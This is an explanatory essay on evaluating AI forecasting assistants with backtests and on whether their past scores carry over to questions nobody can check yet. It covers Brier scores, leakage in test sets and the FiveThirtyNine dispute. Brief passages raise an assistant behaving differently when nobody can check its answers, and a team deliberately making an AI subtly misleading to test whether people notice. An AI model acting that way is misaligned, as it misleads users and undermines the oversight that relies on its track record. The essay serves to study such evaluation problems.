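# Testing AI reasoning assistants on past questions, and whether the results carry over to questions nobody can check yet

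## Why help with open questions is tested on past ones

A reasoning assistant is an AI system that gives a person evidence, arguments or estimates while the person forms a judgement. Researchers mostly measure how good such systems are on resolved questions, which already have an answer to score against, such as who won an election or whether a ceasefire held. But people often want help with questions that have no answer yet. *Project ideas* (2024), a list of possible work from the research organisation Forethought, aims for AI to help people reach well-considered beliefs on important issues. Many important issues will not resolve for decades, or at all. Researchers do not yet know how far a good score on resolved questions is evidence that a system will help with unresolved ones.

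In June 2026, *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) announced Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic initiative against colds and flu. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to know its chances, so he asked an AI forecaster sold by the company FutureSearch a more precise question: will the rate of colds in the United States halve by 2040? The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, July 2026). A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, meaning someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

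To judge now whether to rely on 7%, Alexander or a donor to Intercept can look at how the same system did on past questions. Those results matter so much because the other checks are weak. The three forecasts agree, but they may all rest on the same public sources and share the same mistake. Waiting until 2040 may not settle much either. If colds have not halved by then, all three forecasts will look about equally good, and nobody will learn which was closest to the truth.

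### What there is to score

FutureSearch's system returned reasons along with its number, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that Intercept's own plan puts commercial products five to seven or more years away, and that few people may bother with a regular nasal spray against a mild illness. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers can do little with a bare probability, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A tester can therefore score the assistant's own answer, the answer of the person it helps, or the quality of the reasoning, and an assistant can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

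The assistant's own answer is the easiest to score, because its probability can be recorded and later compared with the outcome. By this measure, the best systems are about level with professional forecasters. The professionals beat the top ten bots in the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the margin was not statistically significant.

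The person's answer can differ from the assistant's because people use the assistant's help differently. A user who ignores an excellent assistant gets no benefit from it, and a bad assistant does the most damage to users who copy its answers. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a study of 78 people forecasting in small teams, sorts those who had a language model into three groups. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little added reasoning, "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned with it back and forth.

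Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, covering many kinds of task, and found that people working with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 of a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 of a standard deviation. The results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts much about a particular assistant. Still, the results show that how well an assistant scores and whether it improves people's performance have to be tested separately.

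Reasoning quality is the hardest of these to measure. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of AI forecasters, points out that two models can give similar probabilities, and earn similar scores, through very different reasoning. The study used a language model to grade each forecast on how well the forecaster chose sources, extracted evidence, synthesized it, matched the final probability to the reasoning, and recognized uncertainty. Such grades are attractive because a grader can assign them on the day of the forecast, before any outcome exists.

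In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score over 55,000 written rationales by human forecasters for sixty patterns, such as deriving a base rate from comparable past cases or oversimplifying a complex situation. The combined score correlated only modestly with the accuracy of a single forecast (r = 0.19) and more strongly with a forecaster's accuracy over a season (r = 0.51). It identified likely poor forecasters more reliably than it identified the best. Human graders tended to rate longer rationales higher (r = 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy.

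### Brier score, calibration and assistance gain

The standard measure for probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Testers average this squared error over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

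Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a papal election in which forecasters give each of 100 cardinals a probability of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does become pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. That forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, yet the forecasts are plainly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly here but only by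 a small margin, with about 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other.

The assistance gain is how much more accurate a person is with the assistant than a comparable person is without it. In an example with invented forecasts, two comparable people forecast the answers to four questions, one working alone and one with an assistant, and the assistant also makes its own forecasts.

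| Question | Outcome | Person alone | Person with assistant | Assistant's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| B | No (0) | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| C | No (0) | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| D | Yes (1) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **Mean Brier score** | | **0.165** | **0.075** | **0.0375** |

For the person alone, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.165. The same calculation gives 0.075 for the person with the assistant, so the assistance gain is 0.165 − 0.075 = 0.09, or a Brier score about 55% lower. The assistant alone did even better, because the person moved only part of the way towards its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average. A real trial needs many more people and questions.

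Both sets of forecasts have to answer the same questions. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who knows only an event's true base rate *b*, and always states it, has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That score is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A score of 0.05 would therefore be remarkable on close elections but would not be evidence of skill on rare disasters.

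The comparison group also matters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model as they worked. The control group also had a model, but a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. The trial therefore measures how much a capable forecasting assistant helps compared with a weak chatbot, and the benefit compared with no assistant may be larger or smaller.

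### Backtests and live tests

In a live test, the tester records forecasts before the answer exists and scores them once it is known. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it can take months or years, and developers want to compare this month's model with last month's. A backtest avoids the wait by using questions that have already been resolved. The tester picks a past date, asks the system about events between then and now, and can score the answers the same day. The system is meant to use only information from before the chosen date.

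*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for doing this with machines. People today can't properly practise estimating, from the viewpoint of 1980, how likely the Soviet Union was to collapse, because they know that it did. A model can, if its training data end early enough. The researchers collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and paired them with a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could read only what had appeared before each outcome. Commercial developers now do much the same. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026), they wipe their bot's memory, change its instructions or data, and rerun it on the same past event as often as they like.

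A backtest can score an assistant's own answers, but it is a poor way to measure how much the assistant improves a person's answers, because the person may remember what happened. Schoenegger and colleagues used questions that had not yet resolved, so neither the participants nor the models could know the answers. Such trials can't be scored until the questions resolve, so there is less evidence about assisted people than about assistants alone, and it arrives more slowly.

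A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the event that settles it. The Metaculus Cup, the contest in the Hindustan Times article, has a horizon of about four months. Alexander's question about colds has a horizon of about fourteen years, roughly forty times as long. A backtest could in principle cover that span, but only with a model that had learned nothing from the past fourteen years, and the assistants people use have training data that run nearly to their release. Long-dated questions also tend to go unscored. Some of the questions that Zou and colleagues collected were about events decades away, and about half of the collection had not resolved, so the test set had to leave out the unresolved questions.

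### Three kinds of uncheckable question

A question is uncheckable if there is no answer to score a judgement against when somebody has to use that judgement. A donor deciding this year whether to support Intercept faces all three kinds.

The donor has to act before anyone can know whether colds will halve by 2040. A tester could score the question eventually, but the answer may still be unclear. FutureSearch's system warned that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population and that the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020 to 2026, so a real halving might be impossible to demonstrate.

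The donor should also care whether colds would have halved without Intercept's money, but that question can never be resolved, because nobody will observe a world in which the donors spent their $500 million on something else. Every question about what would have happened under another policy has this problem, and so do many questions that sound like plain requests for a fact. For instance, in *ozziegooen's shortform*, Ozzie Gooen gives the value an organisation has created as an example of something important and hard to verify. Working out that value means comparing the actual world with one in which the organisation did not exist.

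Replacing such a question with a conditional forecast that can be scored can give a misleading answer, as Alexander shows with an example. Suppose the Democrats want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be the stronger presidential candidate, and ask an AI for each one's chance of winning if nominated. The AI might reason that the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, only in an economic crisis, that voters would blame the Republicans for the crisis, and that she would therefore win 90% of the time, against 50% for Newsom. Both numbers could be accurate even if Newsom were the better choice in every situation the party might actually face. The election result can eventually be used to score the forecast for the actual nominee, but it won't show which candidate would have been stronger. Alexander suggests simply asking the AI that causal question anyway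 and accepting that nobody can grade the answer.

Finally, the donor has to decide whether preventing a great many colds is worth more than preventing a few deaths with the same money. There is no agreed standard for a correct answer. Some philosophers hold that enough minor harms add up to something worse than a death, others hold that they never do, and no survey or experiment that both sides would accept can settle it. Zou and colleagues note that forecasting questions are hard but eventually become easy to evaluate, whereas people may struggle to recognise a better answer to an open problem in philosophy even when they see one.

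Alexander's own behaviour shows that a good record may count for little when a new question is unlike the ones used to build it. He asked the same two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They returned 1% and 2.2%. People who share his concerns about AI were putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope. He reasoned that AI forecasters have proved themselves on elections and wars within the next year, and that this treaty was probably outside what they are good at. He also admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view of the world. Whether he was right to set them aside depends on transfer, which means that reliability measured on resolved questions carries over to questions nobody can check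 yet. The argument for transfer rests on several premises that can fail separately.

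## The argument that success on past questions carries over

Lukas Finnveden has made the fullest case that success on past questions carries over. In a January 2024 list of project ideas for Forethought, he proposed finding ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then using them on questions without known answers. Researchers could backtest one method after another and keep those that do best. Finnveden was optimistic that some of these would also help in areas such as philosophy, though he expected extra difficulty there and referred readers to Wei Dai's notes on whether AI can help with philosophy at all.

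One of his examples is an AI trained to point out arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Researchers would have to develop it on questions with known answers, because they need to know which conclusions are false. But someone reading about an unsettled question in ethics could still use its warnings.

### Forecasts of up to a year as a laboratory

That August, Finnveden developed the idea for forecasting in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He divides forecasts by how far ahead they look, because answers are scarcer for longer-range questions. For questions about tomorrow's newspaper, AIs can write the questions, make the forecasts, and read the next day's paper to settle them. That produces so many answers that a model can learn patterns nobody could put into words. Questions about the next 1 to 12 months produce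 too few answers for that, but researchers can still tell different systems to use different strategies, verify that each system follows its strategy, and see which strategies forecast best.

Finnveden expects to have no answers to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, so people will have to judge the AI's reasoning themselves. He wants to use the 1-to-12-month forecasts as a "lab" for learning how to judge it. Researchers would test which kinds of argument tend to hold up, and which ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate forecasts. They would also have a team try to make the AI subtly misleading, to see whether people notice. Ideally, someone would train a competent model on text that stops 3, 30 or even 300 years ago, so that researchers could score long forecasts too.

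He wants the lessons to be as easy for people to understand as possible. "Arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" would be a usable lesson. A 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody understands would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether those reasons still apply to a question about 2040.

### Carrying over a score and carrying over a practice

Score transfer is the claim that an assistant that was right before will probably be right again. Practice transfer is the claim that a reasoning practice that helped before will help again. A reasoning practice is a way of reasoning, such as starting from base rates, that people can describe, test on one set of questions and use on another. Both claims appear in Forethought's list of project ideas, where Finnveden treats AIs systematically getting unseen questions right as a sign that they report the truth without much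 bias. He also hopes experiments will show which heuristics predict best when the evidence is not overwhelming.

A score alone gives little idea of when it will stop holding. In *Causal Inference Across Populations*, Weinberger (2015) imagines a woman who claims she can taste whether the gin or the tonic went into the glass first. Getting 95 out of 100 drinks right is excellent evidence that she can, but she might lose the ability entirely in a room a few degrees warmer. Because nobody knows how she does it, nobody can tell which changes would matter. Similarly, someone who knows only an AI forecaster's Brier score on questions with a four-month horizon has little basis for judging whether it will hold at fourteen years.

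The claim that a practice carries over can hold despite more differences between the questions than the claim that a score does. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whom Weinberger quotes, holds that the more specific the claim, the more closely the two cases have to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has a mean Brier score of 0.12 on one-year questions, and 0.15 when researchers stop it from using base rates. Carrying over the score means claiming that the assistant will also get about 0.12 on fourteen-year questions, which will be wrong if those questions are harder. Carrying over the practice means claiming only that base rates will still help. If the assistant would get 0.20 on the fourteen-year questions with base rates and 0.22 without them, the practice carries over even though the score doesn't.

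Weinberger doubts that this helps Steel much. If a cause raises an outcome by 0.3 in one population, anyone who concludes that it also raises the outcome in another needs a reason to think the effect there is not smaller by 0.3 or more. In the Brier score example, using base rates improved the score by 0.03, so the user needs a reason to think that a longer horizon reduces that improvement by less than 0.03. So practice transfer requires less similarity than score transfer, but someone still has to rule out the large differences.

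Stating when a practice should work helps a finding about it carry over to new questions. Weinberger supposes that 15% of Americans feel sick when they eat cilantro, that a single gene causes this, and that nobody born in Japan has the gene. "Cilantro makes some people sick" is then true in America and false in Japan, while "cilantro makes people with the gene sick" is true in both. Similarly, "base rates help" might fail on long-range questions while "base rates help when there are at least ten comparable past cases" holds. A user can count the comparable cases long before anyone knows the answer. The count would be low for Alexander's question about a treaty to slow down AI, which is a better reason to doubt the forecasts than his dislike of them.

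However, past results often fit several descriptions of the same practice. Weinberger discusses a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that worked by educating mothers. The right lesson for Bangladesh was "educate the person in power", not "educate the mother". But "educate the person who supervises the child" may fit the Tamil Nadu results just as well, and it would lead to different advice for Bangladesh.

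Forecasters face the same problem. Suppose they do well on one-year questions by giving a 2% chance to a certain kind of upheaval. They could conclude that they should always give such upheavals 2%, or that they should estimate the yearly chance and apply it over the length of the question. Both rules give the same forecast for one year, so one-year questions can't show which is right. Over fourteen years, the first rule still gives 2%, while the second gives about 25% if the yearly chance stays the same (1 − 0.98¹⁴).

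### Four premises

Finnveden does not set his argument out as a list of premises, but it depends on these four:

1. The past score reflects reasoning, not knowledge of the outcome.
2. The assistant's reasoning is what makes people more accurate.
3. What worked on the past questions works on the target questions, meaning the uncheckable ones on which somebody wants help.
4. The assistant behaves the same when nobody can check.

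If the first premise is false, testing on past questions won't show which methods work. An assistant that has already read who won an election can forecast the result very well with almost any method.

The second premise is about people. Finnveden writes that AIs should ultimately lead humans towards the truth, "rather than just be right themselves". Someone who copies a good number from an assistant becomes more accurate without following any of its reasoning. That may be fine while the assistant keeps being right, but on a question nobody can check, that person can rely only on the assistant's score on past questions, and so depends on that score carrying over.

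The third premise is about the questions. Finnveden himself expects that experiments may give different results for technical questions, such as whether a piece of code has a backdoor, and for politically charged ones, such as what would happen if the United States made a certain deal with China about AI. Economists have long called a similar problem the Lucas critique, which Russo (2009) summarises in *Comparative process tracing*. A model can forecast the economy well in the short term and still be wrong about the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions once the policy is in place. An assistant that has predicted next quarter's inflation well could fail in the same way when a government asks it which policy to choose.

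The fourth premise is that the assistant still follows the practice on the target questions. It might stop doing so even if the practice would work well there. Finnveden's step from right answers to honest reporting relies on this premise, because right answers on checked questions are direct evidence of honesty only on those questions.

With enough care and patience, researchers can test the first two premises on questions that resolve. The third and fourth are about questions without answers, so no scored test can check them directly. If people understand the lessons, the fourth premise matters less, because they can apply a practice without the assistant or check whether the assistant applied it. The third still matters as much, because a practice that fails on long-range questions fails no matter who uses it.

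### A bound on the error

Machine-learning theorists have studied a version of the third premise. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) asked when a program that learned from one set of examples (the source) will do well on another (the target). One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and is then used for a new user, who receives different email. For a reasoning assistant, the source is the resolved questions and the target is the uncheckable ones.

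In their setting, a rule *h* answers yes or no to every question, and its error ε is the share of questions it gets wrong. For every rule in the class of rules under consideration, they prove that

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½d + λ

The first term on the right, ε_source(h), is the rule's error on the source. For an assistant, this is what a backtest measures.

The divergence *d* measures how different the two sets of questions are, based on how often rules in the class disagree with each other on each set. Any two rules have one rate of disagreement on the source and another on the target, and the largest gap between those rates, across all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. If two rules disagree on 10% of past questions and 40% of target questions, ½*d* is at least 0.30. Calculating *d* doesn't require the right answers, because the rules are compared only with each other. In practice, researchers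 estimate *d* from samples of questions, which adds another term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.

The last term, λ, depends on the best single rule for both sets together. For each rule in the class, add its error on the source to its error on the target. The smallest such sum is λ:

λ = min over all rules h′ of [ε_source(h′) + ε_target(h′)]

If λ is small, at least one rule does well on both sets. If λ is large, no rule does, and good results on the source are no reason to expect good results on the target. With a source error of 0.10, a ½*d* of 0.15 and a λ of 0.05, the target error is at most 0.30.

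Nobody can estimate λ without answers to target questions, because one of its two terms is an error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that anyone with enough target answers to estimate λ accurately would not need the source. In their experiment, they sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative ones, using reviews of other products to help with reviews of clothing. They treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. This assumption was reasonable, but it came from knowledge of language, not from the bound. A user of an AI forecaster would need similar grounds for thinking that one way of reasoning does well over both one year and fourteen years.

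The problem is hard to avoid. Suppose that on every past question a rising trend continued for a year, and that on every target question a rising trend will reverse within fifteen years. If the rules can't use a question's horizon, they can't distinguish the two sets, so *d* is 0. But any rule that is right about one set is wrong about the other, so λ is 1. If the rules can use the horizon, one of them can answer "continues" for short questions and "reverses" for long ones and always be right, so λ is 0. But that rule agrees with "always continues" on every past question and disagrees with it on every target question, so ½*d* is 1. In both cases, "always continues" has a perfect past score and the bound allows it to be wrong about every target question. AI assistants can read dates, so the second case applies to them.

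The bound is also often too loose to give a useful number. In the experiment with reviews, the estimated distance between clothing and books was by itself well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. An assistant may do much better than its bound, so a high bound is not evidence that it will fail. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no answers, not probabilities. If people don't agree on what makes an answer correct, the target error is undefined and the bound can't be applied.

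### The extrapolator's circle

The trouble with λ is one case of a more general problem, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, using Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Nobody can ethically run the experiment on people. To choose which animal to use as a guide, researchers have to know whether people are like rats or like mice in the ways that matter. But it seems they could learn this only by finding out what aflatoxins do to people, and then they wouldn't need either animal.

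Likewise, a tester seems to need to know an AI assistant's accuracy on fourteen-year questions to show that those questions are like one-year questions in the ways that affect its accuracy.

One option is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the new case, because they won't know of any relevant differences. People would then assume that an AI assistant's results carry over to a new kind of question simply because nobody had looked into it.

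Steel's answer is to compare only selected stages of the mechanism, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps that lead from cause to effect in the animal, then compare the steps where the animal and humans are most likely to differ. Comparing a late step is especially useful if every influence on the outcome has to pass through it. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that an earlier difference that matters would also show up at such a step, so researchers don't need to examine the earlier steps one by one.

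For aflatoxins, this worked fairly well. In Trott's account, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In the livers of living rats, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and cells where this happened had unusually many mutations of a particular type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded, without giving aflatoxin to anyone, that the rat was the better guide.

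Weinberger objects that the method still assumes the stages nobody compared are alike. Steel can reply that biologists already know a lot about where species tend to differ, and Weinberger grants that this reply has some merit. Researchers know much less about where an AI's reasoning tends to differ from one kind of question to another.

Khosrowi's objection matters more for forecasting than for the aflatoxin case. In that case, people had already been exposed to aflatoxins and developed liver cancer, and the open question was whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B had caused it. Policy makers usually want to predict the effect of something that has not happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country because people hung them over their beds. In another country, people might use the nets for fishing. If nobody there has received a net, nobody can observe the crucial middle stage,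 which is how people use them. Questions about distant events have the same gap, because many of the steps that lead to the outcome have not happened yet.

### Whether reasoning has stages to compare

An assistant that makes a forecast goes through steps that people can inspect. It interprets the question, gathers sources, chooses comparable past cases, adjusts for what is unusual about this one, and settles on a probability. A donor to Intercept could check these steps today, without waiting until 2040. The donor could check whether the sources support the claim that more than 200 viruses cause colds, whether the past cases are really comparable, and whether the assistant worked in the same way as it did on past questions that it got right.

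This is weaker than the comparison of rats and humans because biologists observed what happened inside cells, while a tester often sees only the assistant's account of its reasoning, which may not describe how it reached its answer. Finnveden therefore wants researchers to verify that a system follows the strategy they gave it.

The other reason is that a tester can learn very little from the last stage. Damage to DNA was a useful stage to compare because biologists had independent reasons to connect it with cancer. All of an assistant's reasoning leads to its final probability, but a tester can't tell whether 7% is a good forecast just by looking at it. To find out whether a certain kind of evidence leads to good probabilities over fourteen years, the tester needs outcomes from fourteen years later. A tester who checks the earlier steps can catch bad reasoning, such as an invented source,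 but can't show that good reasoning of this kind is accurate that far ahead.

Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately as a partial remedy for the bed nets. Researchers could catch mosquitoes in the second country to check that the insecticide kills them, and ask people there what they would do with a free net. A tester could split up a long-range forecast in the same way. Whether colds halve by 2040 depends partly on how late new medicines tend to arrive and how many people keep using a preventive spray. Resolved questions exist on both subjects, so the tester can score the assistant on them. Those scores don't show how the parts fit together, or whether the outcome will also depend on something else. The method also works better for some questions than others. The tester can score forecasts of delays for many past medicines, but very few past treaties resemble one that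 would slow down AI.

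## How the answer leaks into a test on past questions

The first premise, that a past score reflects reasoning, can be false because of leakage. Leakage is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the system, the person using it or the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues looked for leakage in several question sets that researchers use for backtests and found more than one route.

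### Questions whose presence reveals the answer

A backtest that includes only resolved questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and promises to mark the answer. Nobody in 2035 could be sure that the answer was "no", so it must be "yes". Similarly, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester who had the answer in 2025 could only have had a "no". A forecaster that knew the test was run in 2025 could work this out without knowing anything about her health.

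Danny Halawi and colleagues built a dataset in 2024 from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset could be answered without forecasting for this reason. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

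A rough calculation shows how much leaked answers could matter. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* reports that Halawi's forecasting system had an average Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. If leaks let the system get 3.8% of the questions exactly right, and it would otherwise have scored 0.179 on them, its average improved by about 0.007, which is small compared with the 0.03 by which it trailed the crowd. At 10% of questions, the improvement would be about 0.018, which could easily change the ranking of two good forecasters.

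Researchers can also write questions after the event, using news reports. News mostly covers things that happened, and the details in the questions often give the answer away. One question in a dataset by Dai, Teehan and Ren is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought of that question beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

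One test of how much the wording alone gives away used a small language model from 2021, trained to answer these questions without any documents. The model was too old to know about the events, but it still got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%, and up to 80% of questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, it got only 55% and 59%. So this problem is much worse for questions written after the fact.

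Such datasets also leave out some reasonable questions. In 2024, someone could have asked what a company's revenue would be in autumn 2025. If the company shut down in early 2025, the answer would be zero, but journalists would soon stop writing about it, so nobody would generate the question.

### Search results that reflect later events

Most AI forecasters search the web, so a tester has to hide pages published after the chosen date. Search engines can filter by date, but publishers update pages without changing the date, and old pages can carry new comments or sidebars. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize.

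Even if every page is dated correctly, today's search engine determines which ones come first. A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, prominently showed articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack that made the date famous came in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary pages about the date and none about the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. Paleka and colleagues suspect that later events moved some pages up the ranking, but they can't prove it from outside the search engine. If they are right, a forecaster could get a hint from which old articles appear, even if none of them mentions the outcome.

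A tester can filter out pages that mention later events, but this doesn't correct the ranking, and it can introduce a new error. Suppose an article wrongly predicted that a ceasefire would hold, and its publisher later added a note saying the ceasefire had collapsed. A forecaster at the time might have believed the prediction, but the filter removes the whole article, so it can't mislead the AI.

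### What the model already knows

A model can also learn outcomes during training. Testers try to prevent this by using only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer. The date may cover only the main training run, even if the developer later trains the model on newer material.

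Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and its answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't treat this as proof of a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit by October and the answer may have been a guess. A developer's standing instructions can also reveal later events. Anthropic's instructions for one version of Claude, with a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

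A model can also draw on other people's forecasts. Starting in May 2023, people on Manifold bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasons. A model that has read their forecasts can match human accuracy by copying them. Copying may be useful to someone who wants a summary of informed opinion, but it is little help on a question that no good forecaster has considered. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast openly and scoring how much the model improves on it.

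All these routes could inflate backtest scores, but Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that closing the routes would lower the published results.

### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

One well-known result looked much worse on new questions. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman. The bot used GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against an event, weigh them, and settle on a probability. On 177 past events from the forecasting site Metaculus, its accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one event. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that because crowds forecast better than almost any individual, a bot that matched a crowd was superhuman too.

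The test relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff and on a date limit for news articles. Critics quickly questioned both. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. When a critic searched Google for that subject with a date limit of October 2023, the first result was an article dated August 2022 that its publisher had updated in April 2024. The bot's code checked the publication date stored in each page, but for this article that date was also in 2022. GPT-4o also knew that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question. One of the bot's makers replied that the team had screened for leaks more carefully than the critics assumed.

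FutureSearch, which disclosed that its own business would suffer if such a simple bot worked, raised a different objection. The bot had beaten the crowd only after its makers adjusted its probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review built around Metaculus's own analyses, gives Brier scores of 0.0999 for the bot before the adjustment, 0.0934 after it, and 0.0952 for the crowd. The adjustment, called Platt scaling, uses a formula to make probabilities more or less extreme so that they better match how often events happen. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same adjustment.

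Halawi had already run the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, and FutureSearch cited those results too. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, so the gap between bot and crowd is more informative. On the original questions the bot was within 0.005 of the crowd, with or without the adjustment, and on the new ones it was 0.054 behind.

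This rerun is good evidence against the claim that the bot matched the crowd in general, but it doesn't show how much leakage contributed, because the questions also changed. The rerun was informal, though *AI forecasting in 2026* relies on it to explain why the claim is in doubt. Newer bots have come close to professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, as in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, so the dispute is weak evidence about how good today's systems are.

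### Estimating how much leakage raised a score

Testers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its cutoff with its scores on later ones. If it did much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it memorized the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly flag a model that memorized none of them.

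One study tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so the outcomes should not have been in its training data. It compared results on the earlier half of the questions with those on the later half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models had significantly better Brier scores on the earlier half, by up to 0.061. The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff, and its knowledge grows stale after that.

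A backtest score therefore reflects a mix of skill, recency and leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone aren't enough to separate them. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff. Without leakage, it might have scored anywhere from 0.12 to 1, the worst possible score, so leakage could account for anything from 0 to 0.88. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because it could have improved the earlier score enough to offset poor reasoning on those questions.

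Outside information can narrow the range. One method compares questions that resolved just before a model's known training cutoff with questions that resolved just after. It assumes that, for questions of similar difficulty, the model's error without leakage would change gradually over time, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff is therefore a sign of leakage. But the method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it may miss some because the training data may include few articles about events just before that date.

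The other method uses a second model, the control, that has not seen any of the outcomes. These invented Brier scores show how it works:

| | Before the audited model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Control model | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

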